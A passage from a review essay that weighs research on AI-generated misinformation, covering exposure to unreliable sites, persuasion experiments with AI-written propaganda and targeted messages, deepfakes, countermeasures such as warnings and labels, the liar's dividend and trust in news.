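Some good evidence supports the claim that people seek this content out. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* separates searches for a particular unreliable site from all other searches. Among popular searches, users went on to engage with an unreliable site 92.6% of the time when they were looking for one and 0.3% of the time when they weren't. Budak and colleagues add that only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to extremist channels in one study, and that when the far-right network Parler went offline in 2021, its users found fringe content elsewhere, so their overall consumption of it did not noticeably fall.

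Demand is harder to separate from supply than it appears from these numbers. Someone who types the name of an unreliable site into a search engine may have heard of it from a post in their feed. Recommendation algorithms also learn from what people click and influence what they click next. Budak and colleagues acknowledge this feedback and don't claim that algorithms have no effect.

If these exposure estimates are broadly right, they count against the theory that AI does harm by increasing the amount of false content. People who want false stories already have plenty, as Simon, Altay and Mercier argued, and people who don't want them mostly don't visit the places where more would appear. But this reasoning is weaker for content that people see without looking for it, such as a fake video in an ordinary feed.

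Most of the evidence on exposure comes from the United States and Western Europe, and it is weaker for other countries. Budak and colleagues expect people elsewhere to see more false and extremist content. In 2020, only 13% of the hours that Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to countries other than the US. As of 2021, it had human reviewers for 70 of the 110 languages it offered its services in. Some countries also lack reliable news outlets that could compete with the false stories.

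### Small groups and misleading true stories

Serious harm is possible even when average exposure is low, because the few people who see a lot of false content may do something terrible. Even one per cent of American adults is over two and a half million people. Moore and colleagues calculate that their 26.2% represents nearly 68 million Americans, who made 1.5 billion visits. They warn that exposure may have contributed to political violence such as the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, even though fewer people were visiting these sites. They have no data on whether it did. Budak and colleagues also take this risk seriously and want platforms and researchers to measure exposure among the heaviest consumers as well as the typical user, so the two groups disagree less than it may appear. Average exposure helps to assess claims that misinformation swings national opinion, but not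 the risk of violence.

The more important dispute is about what to count. In *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (2024), Ecker, Tay and colleagues reply to the view that misinformation is not a significant problem for society, arguing that its prevalence is "nonnegligible if reasonably inclusive definitions are applied" and that it has causal effects on important beliefs and behaviours. Berger (2024), who writes about extremism, objects to Budak and colleagues on similar grounds, saying they refuted only "three very specific claims".

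Ecker and colleagues are right that estimates of exposure depend on how false content is defined. Bovet and Makse's share of problematic tweets rises from 10% to 25% when extremely biased sites are included. But broadening the definition doesn't show that the added content does any harm. Showing harm requires measuring the content's effect as well as its audience.

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) did this for COVID-19 vaccines in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*. Watts is also one of the authors of the paper by Budak and colleagues, which makes the result more interesting, because it is the strongest case against being reassured by low exposure to labelled misinformation. The method is a version of the formula for average shifts in opinion:

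> total effect of a story = number of views × effect of one view

To estimate the effect of one view, the researchers showed vaccine stories to a total of 18,725 people in experiments and asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. They couldn't test every story this way, so they used ratings from crowd workers and a machine-learning model to predict the effect of 13,206 links that had circulated on Facebook in early 2021. They multiplied each link's predicted effect by the number of times US users had seen it, added up the results and divided by the roughly 233 million US Facebook users.

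Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced people's intention to get vaccinated more per view than other vaccine stories did. But few people saw them, and Allen, Watts and Rand estimate that they lowered the average user's intention by only 0.05 percentage points. Unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines lowered it by 2.28 points, or 46 times as much. One of the most viewed was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who had died two weeks after being vaccinated. It had nearly 55 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories together.

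A weaker message can do more harm if it reaches more people. Suppose a false story lowers intentions by 2 points per person and reaches a million people, for a total effect of 2 million points. A misleading story that lowers intentions by half a point per person but reaches 50 million people has a total effect of 25 million points.

The 2.28-point estimate is much less certain than the view counts. People in the experiments stated their intentions right after reading, and some of the effect probably faded. The calculation also assumes that an effect measured in a survey carries over to someone scrolling through Facebook, and that the effects of many stories add up. These assumptions could make the total far too high. They matter less for the comparison between flagged and unflagged stories, because they apply to both and only a very large error could eliminate a 46-fold difference.

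In this study, flagged falsehoods had a tiny effect, as Budak and colleagues would expect, but misinformation defined more broadly had a much larger one, as Ecker and colleagues would expect. The study also suggests that exposure patterns can change quickly. Budak and colleagues cite a count in which fewer than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. By 2021, stories that raised doubts about vaccines were among the most viewed on Facebook.

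The doctor's death was real, and the story did its damage because a well-known newspaper published it and tens of millions of people saw it. Being able to generate text cheaply with AI gives a propagandist neither a well-known publisher nor a large audience. But studies that count visits to fake news websites would completely miss similar AI content, such as an accurate but alarming summary that leaves out how rare the deaths were.

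### AI-made political content in feeds

The browser panels above end before ChatGPT was released. Counts of AI-made posts are available for 2024, but they don't measure how many people saw those posts. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) analysed 24.7 million tweets about the US presidential election, posted by 3.1 million users between July and September 2024. They trained a classifier to detect AI-written text and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each of about 2.5 million images was AI-generated. These methods classified 1.37% of the tweets and 12.33% of the images as AI-generated.

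The text figure of 1.37% is too small to trust. The classifier did well on a test set that was half human and half AI, but real tweets are overwhelmingly human. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 100 human-written tweets, it would flag 1% of all tweets even if AI had written none of them, which would account for most of the figure. The classifier may also miss AI text that someone has edited, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

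This problem affects the image figure less because that figure is nine times larger. But the test images came from a general web collection, a set of AI-generated pictures found on Twitter and two sites that showcase AI art. AI-generated and real images may be easier to tell apart in these sources than among campaign posters and edited memes. AI-generated images are also not necessarily misleading. Many of the images counted may be jokes or illustrations that nobody would take for a photograph, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether they deceived anyone.

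The most quoted finding is that 3% of text sharers and 10% of image sharers were responsible for 80% of the AI content of each type. The paper's totals show that the 3% cannot be a share of the people who shared AI texts. About 171,000 people shared some 340,000 AI texts. If 3% of them had shared 80% of the texts, the other 97% would have shared only about 68,000, or less than one each, but everyone in the group shared at least one by definition.

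The 3% must therefore be a share of all 3.1 million people who tweeted about the election, or about 93,000 people. They make up more than half of everyone who shared any AI text, and they averaged only about three AI texts each over three months. By the same reasoning, the image group is about 38,000 people, who averaged around six AI images each. AI content looks concentrated mainly because most users shared none of it. About 5.5% of users shared an AI text, and 23% of those who posted images shared an AI image. This group is broad compared with the 0.1% of users who did 80% of the fake news sharing on Twitter in 2016.

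Chen and colleagues suggest that a broader group of sharers may expose more people to AI content. That's plausible, but they counted posts and didn't measure who saw them. Ninety thousand people with few followers could have a smaller audience than one famous account. They also identified the accounts whose AI posts got the most retweets, using a score that is high only for users with many AI posts that each got many retweets. Of the 128 top accounts for images, 82.8% paid for X Premium, which gives a user's posts priority in replies and searches, so their images probably reached more people than the average AI image. Of the 88 with a clear political affiliation, 64 leaned right and 24 left.

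The view counts available for some individual deepfakes should be interpreted as carefully as those for the Russian posts on Facebook. Budak and colleagues mention a study that found 31 deepfake videos on YouTube with more than 500,000 views each. For comparison, the 20 most viewed Facebook posts in the US in the first quarter of 2023 together had 776 million views, which was only 0.04% of all Facebook views in the country that quarter.

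## Experiments with single messages: AI-written text, targeted ads and deepfakes

Survey experiments can measure how false content affects the people who see it, which exposure records can't. In the simplest kind, people read or watch a single article, advertisement or video. Many of these experiments used AI models that are now obsolete, so they show what AI could already do in 2021 or 2023 rather than what it can do today.

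### AI-written articles and arguments

In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran the experiment reported in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They started with six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert propaganda campaigns from Iran or Russia. For each one, they gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 davinci a sentence or two containing the main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. The model wrote three new articles on each topic.

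The researchers also summarized each original article in a one-sentence thesis, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. Then 8,221 American adults rated their agreement with four of the six theses without reading anything about them. They read articles on the other two topics before rating those theses.

Without an article, 24.4% of respondents agreed with a thesis. After reading the real propaganda, 47.4% agreed, and after reading GPT-3's version, 43.5% did. When the researchers discarded the two of the 18 AI articles that failed to make the intended point, agreement rose to 45.6%, which was not significantly different from the 47.4% for the real propaganda.

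Goldstein and colleagues also estimate that AI could outperform the original propaganda, with 52.7% agreement, if a fluent English speaker improved the instructions and used the best of the three articles on each topic. That number is probably too high, because the "best" article was the one that scored highest in the same survey, and it scored highest partly by luck. A real propagandist would have to choose an article before seeing the scores.

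A 19-percentage-point jump from one short article is very large for political persuasion, probably because most of these claims were obscure. Few Americans have a settled view on who offered to pay for the border wall, so an article asserting an answer may be all the information they have.

Effects are much smaller on familiar political questions. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans, run in November and December 2022 using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message, and rated it again. The AI messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.62 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.81, compared with a neutral text on a topic such as the history of skiing. Messages written by ordinary people raised it by 3.36 and 2.35 points,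 so neither kind of message was clearly more persuasive. In the third experiment, on four other policies including a carbon tax, AI messages raised support by an average of 3.15 points.

These figures are averages on a scale, while Goldstein and colleagues counted people who agreed, so the 3 points and the 19 aren't directly comparable. But the gap is big enough that the choice of topic probably explains much of it.

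In the gun control experiment, about 94% of those who read an AI message thought a human had written it. The AI messages worked better on people who already favoured the policy. In an exploratory analysis, someone who started 20 points more supportive moved about one point further. This matters to a campaign, which gains little from moving people already on its side.

AI could also write convincing false tweets. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Spitale and colleagues asked 697 people to judge whether tweets were true or false. The participants scored 0.92 out of 1 at recognising false tweets written by humans and 0.89 at recognising those written by GPT-3. The difference is statistically significant but small.

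Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled studies that directly compared AI and human persuaders, from a search that ended in May 2025. Only seven studies qualified, including the two by Goldstein and Bai and their colleagues, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates in total. The average difference was 0.02 SD in AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. AI and humans were therefore about equally persuasive on average, which doesn't mean that AI has no effect.

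The average combines seven comparisons of single messages with five of conversations, and the human rivals range from amateur writers to real propagandists. When Hölbling and colleagues accounted for the AI model, format and subject together, AI's performance relative to humans was about half an SD worse in single messages than in conversations. But this analysis estimated six numbers from only 12 results, and it also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than the much more capable GPT-4. The researchers warn that it may fit noise. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that newer systems beat even professional persuaders in conversations, so the tie no longer holds there.

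A tie is still useful to a propagandist, since AI text costs almost nothing to produce, though it doesn't help with finding readers.

### Fitting the message to the reader

In the 2016 US presidential election, the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used data from 50 million Facebook users to target political ads. Writing a different ad for every voter would have been too expensive then, but AI can now do it cheaply.

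Studies published in 2024 had conflicting results on whether messages tailored to the reader work better than generic ones. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, ran four studies of what they call a "manipulation machine", which would infer people's personalities from the text they read and tailor political ads to match. They found that ads worked better when matched to personality. Matz and colleagues also reported gains from AI messages tailored to psychological traits. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no gain over a generic message.

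Hackenburg and Margetts asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, such as their age, education, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote 200-word arguments, each for one of four political positions. Most participants read an argument fitted to between one and nine of their own traits. Others read one fitted to traits they didn't have, or a generic one written without any information about the reader. A control group read nothing. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of message raised support compared with the control group.

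| Message | Average of four issues | Support for NATO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted to the reader's own traits | 4.83 | 5.62 |
| Fitted to the wrong traits | 3.12 | 0.96 |
| Generic | 6.20 | 8.37 |

In the NATO column, the choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. Comparing only the first two rows suggests that targeting makes a message almost six times as persuasive, while comparing the first row with the third suggests that targeting makes it a third less persuasive. Both comparisons use the same targeted messages, and both differences are statistically significant.

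The comparison with a mismatched message shows that a poor match can make an ad less persuasive. It doesn't show that targeting is worth the trouble, because a campaign could instead send everyone its best single message. Targeted ads need to be compared with that message. Comparing them with mismatched ads, a weak generic ad or no ad can't settle the question. Some of the reported gains from targeting may therefore be real without giving a campaign any reason to target.

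Averaged over the four issues, the fitted messages did not differ significantly from either alternative. The study may have been too small to detect a benefit. The reported p-value of 0.226 for the difference between fitted and generic messages implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better for the fitted messages. A small advantage for targeting is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least with the July 2023 version of GPT-4 and this kind of instruction.

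Teeny and Matz objected that GPT-4 had not personalised the messages enough, and that "simple sociodemographics" are a poor substitute for detailed psychological information. The data give the first point some support, since readers of personalised messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say that the message would best persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves. Adding more traits didn't significantly help. One explanation Hackenburg and Margetts offer is that GPT-4 flattened each group into a stereotype, which could put off its members.

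On the second point, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answer that campaigns have data on age, race and party but usually not personality profiles. They also stress that their experiment measured changes in attitude directly, unlike several of the studies their critics cite. This matters because, as Bai and colleagues point out, people can have a higher opinion of a message without changing their minds.

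*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one on controversial American issues. But Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier work by Tappin and colleagues in which messages targeted by demographic and political traits were more persuasive than untargeted ones, though only on some issues.

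There is fairly good evidence that tailoring a one-off message to a few demographic facts about the reader makes it only slightly more persuasive, if at all. The evidence on psychological targeting is weaker, and a chatbot that learns about someone during a conversation can use far more information than these messages did.

### Fake images and video

In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) tested whether visual falsehoods persuade people more than written ones, in an experiment with 982 Americans. They presented false claims as text, with AI-generated still images, or with real videos taken out of context. The claims were about either the 2014 disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 or Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

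People did not consistently find the visual versions more credible or engaging than text. The exception was the out-of-context video about Ukraine. This kind of deception doesn't require AI, since anyone can put a false caption on an old clip. The experiment didn't include AI-generated video, so it doesn't show how a convincing deepfake of a politician would compare.

Individual cases show that such videos can fool well-informed people. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared a fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv. The video appeared days after the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran, when Iranian retaliation was plausible. A single case can't show whether Araud would also have believed a written report of the same attack.

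### The 2026 meta-analysis

Valenzuela and Herasimenka use the story to introduce broader evidence from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Swiss-based consortium of researchers they both work with. The IPIE's *Confronting Misinformation Produced by Generative AI* pools experiments on AI-made falsehoods. It covers 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. Some of these effects concern how believable AI misinformation is, and others how well countermeasures work.

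#### How believable people find it

People rate AI-generated text as more accurate and credible in recent studies than in earlier ones, while their ratings of deepfakes and other visual fakes have fallen. Valenzuela and Herasimenka conclude that text is now the more immediate threat, and say that people often find false AI text more believable than true information. They suggest that the public has become suspicious of images because of crude fakes, such as hands with seven fingers.

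The trend is weak evidence for ranking the two dangers, because studies from different years also differ in their topics, their participants and the quality of their fakes. Viewers will be sceptical of a video with visible flaws, but researchers can't infer much from that about newer videos without those flaws. Experiments that show the same claim as text to some people and as video to others avoid this problem.

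It also matters which outcome a study measures. Ratings of accuracy and credibility record what people think of a message, but someone can call an article credible without changing their view of the issue, or be persuaded by an article they don't trust. In the study by Goldstein and colleagues, only 38.7% of respondents found the original propaganda trustworthy, yet reading it nearly doubled agreement with its claims.

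#### What reduces the effect

Giving people information before they saw false content worked most consistently of the countermeasures in the IPIE's review. Examples include a short explanation of how AI generates text, a reminder that AI makes mistakes, or a prompt to think about accuracy. Valenzuela and Herasimenka report that such steps lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 SD, or about 4 to 11 points on a 0 to 100 scale with an SD of 25.

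Labels marking content as AI-generated or misleading had much less predictable effects. They lowered the content's credibility modestly on average, but some did nothing or backfired, depending on their wording, design and timing. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2026) tested AI labels, fact-check labels and community notes on 1,018 people in the Netherlands and drew similarly cautious conclusions in *No Easy Fix to Countering AI-Generated Visual Disinformation*.

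Making people trust AI-generated information less may also leave much of its influence intact. The two experiments in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, with 1,223 participants in total, measured how far a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning. A warning beforehand made participants trust AI-generated information less in general, but did not significantly reduce the influence of the article they then read. A disclaimer did not help either. Debunking the article's claims afterwards did reduce its influence, but only combining the warning with debunking removed it entirely.

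This doesn't necessarily contradict the IPIE's finding, because the outcomes measured are different. Someone can doubt AI in general, rate an article as not very credible, and still use what it said when thinking about the subject. Explaining what is wrong with a particular falsehood seems to help remove its influence. General warnings may also make people more doubtful of true content.

These experiments used a text article, so the results may not hold for deepfakes. False beliefs may be harder to correct when they come from a video, because viewers remember seeing the event. But a viewer who accepts that the video is fake loses the only evidence for the event, whereas a reader who rejects one of an article's arguments may still believe the others.

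### Seeing a claim more than once

Most of these experiments show people a false claim once, but a determined propagandist would repeat it. Goldstein and colleagues point out that AI could produce many articles making the same claim in different words, and that these would be harder to detect than copies of one text.

Repetition matters because people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) gathered 182 studies from 1977 to 2025, with 366 effects and 31,184 participants. One reason was concern about publication bias, journals' tendency to prefer positive results, which can make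 an effect look bigger than it is.

Large numbers of AI articles could also mislead readers about how many sources support a claim. If the border wall story appears on three websites in different words, a reader may count three independent sources when there is only one author. Unlike the effect of familiarity, this would be a mistaken inference about evidence, and it could persuade even a careful reader.

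Distrust of the source should limit the illusory truth effect, because it gives people a reason to reject a claim even if it sounds familiar. But they have to distrust the source enough and remember it when they judge the claim, and people often remember a claim long after forgetting where they heard it. In the debunking experiments, the misleading article influenced participants' reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to AI, so knowing that AI wrote something may not protect people much.

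The effect of repetition also depends on who sees the stories. If the people who see them repeatedly are mostly a small group of heavy users who already agree with them, repetition will make those users more certain but persuade few other people.

### Attentive readers and immediate answers

All the persuasion estimates above come from conditions unusually favourable to the persuader. Goldstein and colleagues, for example, dropped people who failed attention checks or finished the survey in under three minutes. On social media, many of those people would have scrolled past the article.

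Participants also answered soon after reading, usually without hearing from the other side, so these experiments don't show how much of the effect lasts. If an article reached 1 person in 100 and half its effect lasted, even GPT-3's 19-point jump would raise agreement across the population by only about 0.1 points. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues more generally that AI's ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence.

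Making people pay attention to a message and questioning them immediately afterwards usually inflates its measured effect. This happens to both messages in a comparison, so the comparison is more reliable than the size of either effect. The finding that AI and human writers were about equally persuasive is therefore more trustworthy than the 19-point jump. But forced attention can also hide a real difference between messages. A targeted ad might work by getting the right person to stop scrolling, and a fake video might get almost everyone to stop. An experiment that makes people read the dull version too will miss that advantage, so it may underestimate the benefit of targeting or video.

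The countermeasures are also likely to have smaller effects outside these experiments, because the researchers showed participants the warning or correction directly. On a real platform, many people who see a falsehood will never see its correction.

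## Experiments and surveys on distrust: do AI fakes make people doubt what is true?

Some writers expect AI fakes to do most of their damage by making people doubt genuine evidence. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper about the International Criminal Court, calls deception "only half the problem" because people may also reject true recordings as false. *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) summarises Ferrara's stronger prediction that societies will rationally discount all digital evidence once fakes are everywhere and look real, because checking evidence will cost far more than faking it.

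### How well people judge true news

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 303 results from 67 papers in which people rated the accuracy of both true news and news that fact-checkers had found false. The papers covered 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Pfänder and Altay used two measures:

> discernment = average rating of true news − average rating of false news
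>
> scepticism bias = error on true news − error on false news

The error is the distance from a perfect score. If people believe 70% of true stories, their error on true news is 30 points, and if they believe 20% of false stories, their error on false news is 20 points. A positive scepticism bias means people doubt true news more than they believe false news.

Suppose that people at first believe 70% of true stories and 30% of false ones. A warning about fakes could then change their judgement in two quite different ways:

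| | True stories believed | False stories believed | Discernment | Scepticism bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the warning | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 0 |
| After, if they doubt everything more | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 20 points |
| After, if they judge better | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 0 |

Belief in false stories falls to 20% either way, so both outcomes would look like a success in a study that showed people only false stories. But when most news is true, general doubt mostly leads people to reject true stories. If 1% of stories are false, someone who reads 1,000 stories would believe one fewer false story and reject 99 more true ones. That could still be worthwhile if the false story were dangerous enough, such as one about a fake cure that stops someone seeing a doctor.

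In the real data, discernment was large, at 1.12 SD, and positive in 298 of the 303 results. The scepticism bias was much smaller, at 0.32 SD. People can usually tell true news from false when asked, and they err more by doubting true news than by believing false news. Much of that doubt is partisan, since people were too sceptical of stories that favoured the other political side but showed no significant scepticism bias towards stories that favoured their own.

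The direction of the bias also depends on how researchers choose the stories. Most studies took their false stories from fact-checking websites, and these may be easier to recognise than the average falsehood. Three papers collected headlines automatically, soon after news outlets published them. In those papers, participants were worse at telling true from false and were too credulous rather than too sceptical. The evidence that people doubt true news too much is therefore weaker than the evidence that they can tell true from false.

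Very few of these papers used AI-made falsehoods, and the meta-analysis does not compare people who had heard about AI fakes with people who hadn't, so it doesn't estimate how much AI adds to the doubt.

### Warnings about AI

*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring that, with an experiment on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to fake a news story in which Vladimir Putin is convicted of war crimes. A second group watched a video about using the same tools to make art (a poem and picture of a car made of potatoes). A third group watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight headlines with images, four genuine and four AI-generated, and said whether each event had happened.

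The disinformation video raised the odds of calling an item false by 16%. For people who would otherwise call half the items false, that means calling about 54% false. The increase was similar for genuine and fake items, and people got no better at telling them apart. The art video had a slightly smaller effect, which did not differ significantly from zero or from the effect of the disinformation video.

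This is only modest evidence that such warnings spread doubt. The analysis treated the roughly 7,000 answers as independent, although each person gave eight, which tends to make a result look more certain than it is. When Tulin and colleagues gave each person a single score for leaning towards "true" or "false", the three groups did not differ significantly. Accuracy didn't improve either, which is unsurprising because the videos gave no advice on how to spot a fake. A course that teaches people what to look for might improve accuracy.

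Other kinds of training have had the same side effect. Pfänder and Altay cite studies in which media literacy tips, fact-checks and educational games lowered belief in true news as well as false. They also cite an experiment by Altay, De Angelis and Hoes in which tips that promoted reliable news helped people tell true news from false and raised their trust in traditional media. So training that also tells people what they can rely on can probably avoid at least some of the loss of trust.

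Labels can make people doubt true content too. Altay and Gilardi found that people were sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or written by a human, because they assumed that AI had done all the work. Yet a label may do little to weaken the message it is attached to. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment on over 1,500 Americans in which labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, even though most participants believed the labels. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), fake videos still influenced people who had read a warning, believed it and knew that the video was fake.

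### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what people gain by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno were the first to test it experimentally, in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Their five survey experiments, run between February 2021 and November 2022, included 15,287 American adults.

Each participant read a text report or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The researchers then added a response that they had written for the politician. In one version, the politician claimed that the story was fake and stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days. In another, the politician also called the story fake, but blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters. The researchers modelled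 these responses on real statements, such as a Spanish foreign minister's remark that images of police violence in Catalonia included "fake photos". In four of the experiments, a control group saw no response.

When the report was in text, stressing uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with staying silent, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even people from the opposing party became somewhat more favourable.

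The claims mostly failed against video. Stressing uncertainty didn't raise support in either video experiment. Blaming opponents didn't raise it in February 2021, but did by 0.14 SD in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues suggest the result may have changed because more people had heard of deepfakes by then, or because the second experiment came just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. They also point out that, with video, the politician alleged that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a bolder claim than denying a written story. Part of the gap between text and video may therefore come from the wording of the rebuttals.

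These results are good evidence that politicians can benefit from lying about a scandal, but weaker evidence that AI is responsible. The benefit was most reliable for written stories, which people could fabricate long before AI. In one of the experiments, claiming that a story was misinformation worked only 0.06 SD better than a plain denial, a difference that was not statistically significant. Politicians may therefore gain about as much by saying "I didn't do it". Schiff and colleagues add that plain denials might also work better now that people know about fakes, but their experiment could not test this.

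A single false claim of fakery did not lower general trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was lower after the false claim than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the media got the story right.

#### Does better AI video change the result?

Schiff and colleagues finished collecting data in the month ChatGPT came out. Since then, AI video has become far more convincing and much easier to make, so a politician's claim that a real video is fake should now be more plausible.

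A newer experiment seems at first to confirm this. Grohmann, Halle and Appel ran it in early 2024 and reported it in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026). They showed 182 German-speaking participants, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants had to imagine finding the clip on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

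The contrast with the earlier result is smaller than it looks, because the comparison groups differ. Schiff and colleagues compared a claim of fakery with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which amounts to admitting being drunk at work and would lower anyone's leadership score. Grohmann and colleagues' breakdown of the effect supports this reading. The deepfake claim raised the leadership score by 1.22 points, but only 0.20 of that, about a sixth, came through the belief that the video was fake. The rest may reflect the damage done by apologising, which a plain denial might have avoided just as well.

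The deepfake claim did make people more likely to think that the video was fake, by nearly a point on another seven-point scale. So a politician's claim can cast doubt on genuine video, at least when viewers don't know the politician and have seen no other evidence. In a real scandal, journalists might find witnesses or a second recording. Trust in the media did not differ significantly between the two groups, but a sample this small could easily miss a drop of 0.12 SD, the drop Schiff and colleagues found when they compared a claim of misinformation with an apology.

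Viewers have trouble recognising real footage even when no politician encourages them to doubt it. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), participants who saw a mix of real and AI-generated clips correctly identified only 64% of the real ones. The paper attributes this to people doubting what they see when they know some of it may be AI-generated. But the 64% would show a bias towards doubt only if participants mistook real clips for AI more often than they mistook AI clips for real. If both mistakes were equally common, the simpler explanation is that real and AI clips look alike.

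The finding that false claims of fakery don't work well against video is therefore out of date, but nobody has clearly overturned it. A better test would use today's AI video as the background and compare a deepfake claim with silence, a plain denial and an apology.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* points out that, in court, a commander who says a recording is cloned may benefit even if the judges reject the claim. Someone still has to prove that the recording is authentic, which takes time and expertise. Experiments on voters' opinions would not detect this benefit.

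### Thinking that other people are gullible

Concern about AI fakes may be high partly because of the third-person effect, people's belief that the media mislead others more than themselves. Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, studied this effect in two British surveys of 300 people each and repeated both in the United States. People who thought others were more easily misled than themselves tended to see misinformation as more dangerous. The "because" in the title is plausible, but surveys like these can't rule out the reverse, that worrying about misinformation makes other people seem gullible.

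For example, suppose everyone in a town thinks they have a 10% chance of falling for a particular fake and that their average neighbour has a 40% chance. These beliefs can't both be right, because the neighbours are the same people. If people are right about themselves, worry based on the 40% is four times too high. But they may be right about their neighbours and overconfident about themselves, in which case the worry is justified.

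The meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay suggests that people underestimate how well others can spot ordinary false news. For AI images, overconfidence looks more likely. In an experiment by Tulin and colleagues, Canadians were barely better than chance at telling real events from AI-made ones, although the researchers had chosen items of moderate difficulty. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) describes comments on videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Users worried that less media-literate people would misinterpret the videos, but some admitted that they had forgotten they were watching AI.

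Alarming coverage can add to the concern. *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2024) reports an American experiment in which some people read a text that indiscriminately stressed the dangers of disinformation and others read a balanced one. The alarming text made disinformation seem more dangerous and increased support for heavy restrictions on online speech. The balanced text made it seem less dangerous and did not increase support for restrictions. Exaggerated warnings may therefore do political harm even if they never make anyone doubt a true story.

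### Why falling trust doesn't show that AI is to blame

People who say they trust the news less may still use it more. *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025) tested this in an experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. One group looked at three pairs of pictures and guessed which picture in each pair was AI-generated. The control group saw similar pairs of real pictures and answered questions unrelated to AI.

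In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues report that the quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 SD and lowered trust in news, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, by 0.1 SD. But daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5%. Five months later, the share of subscribers who had stayed was 1.1% higher, which meant about a third fewer cancellations. Their explanation is that a reliable source becomes more valuable when there is more misinformation, even if readers trust it a little less.

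This is evidence against the prediction that people will respond to AI fakes by discounting everything. But it may not apply to everyone, because these readers already had a newspaper they thought worth reading. Someone who considers every outlet dishonest has no obvious alternative and might stop following the news.

A survey that measured only trust would have recorded the 0.1 SD drop and missed the extra visits. It is also hard to isolate AI's effect in surveys that track trust over the years, because AI arrived everywhere at about the same time as many other changes. Pfänder and Altay mention populist leaders' attacks on journalists and people's growing avoidance of news, both of which could lower trust even without AI.

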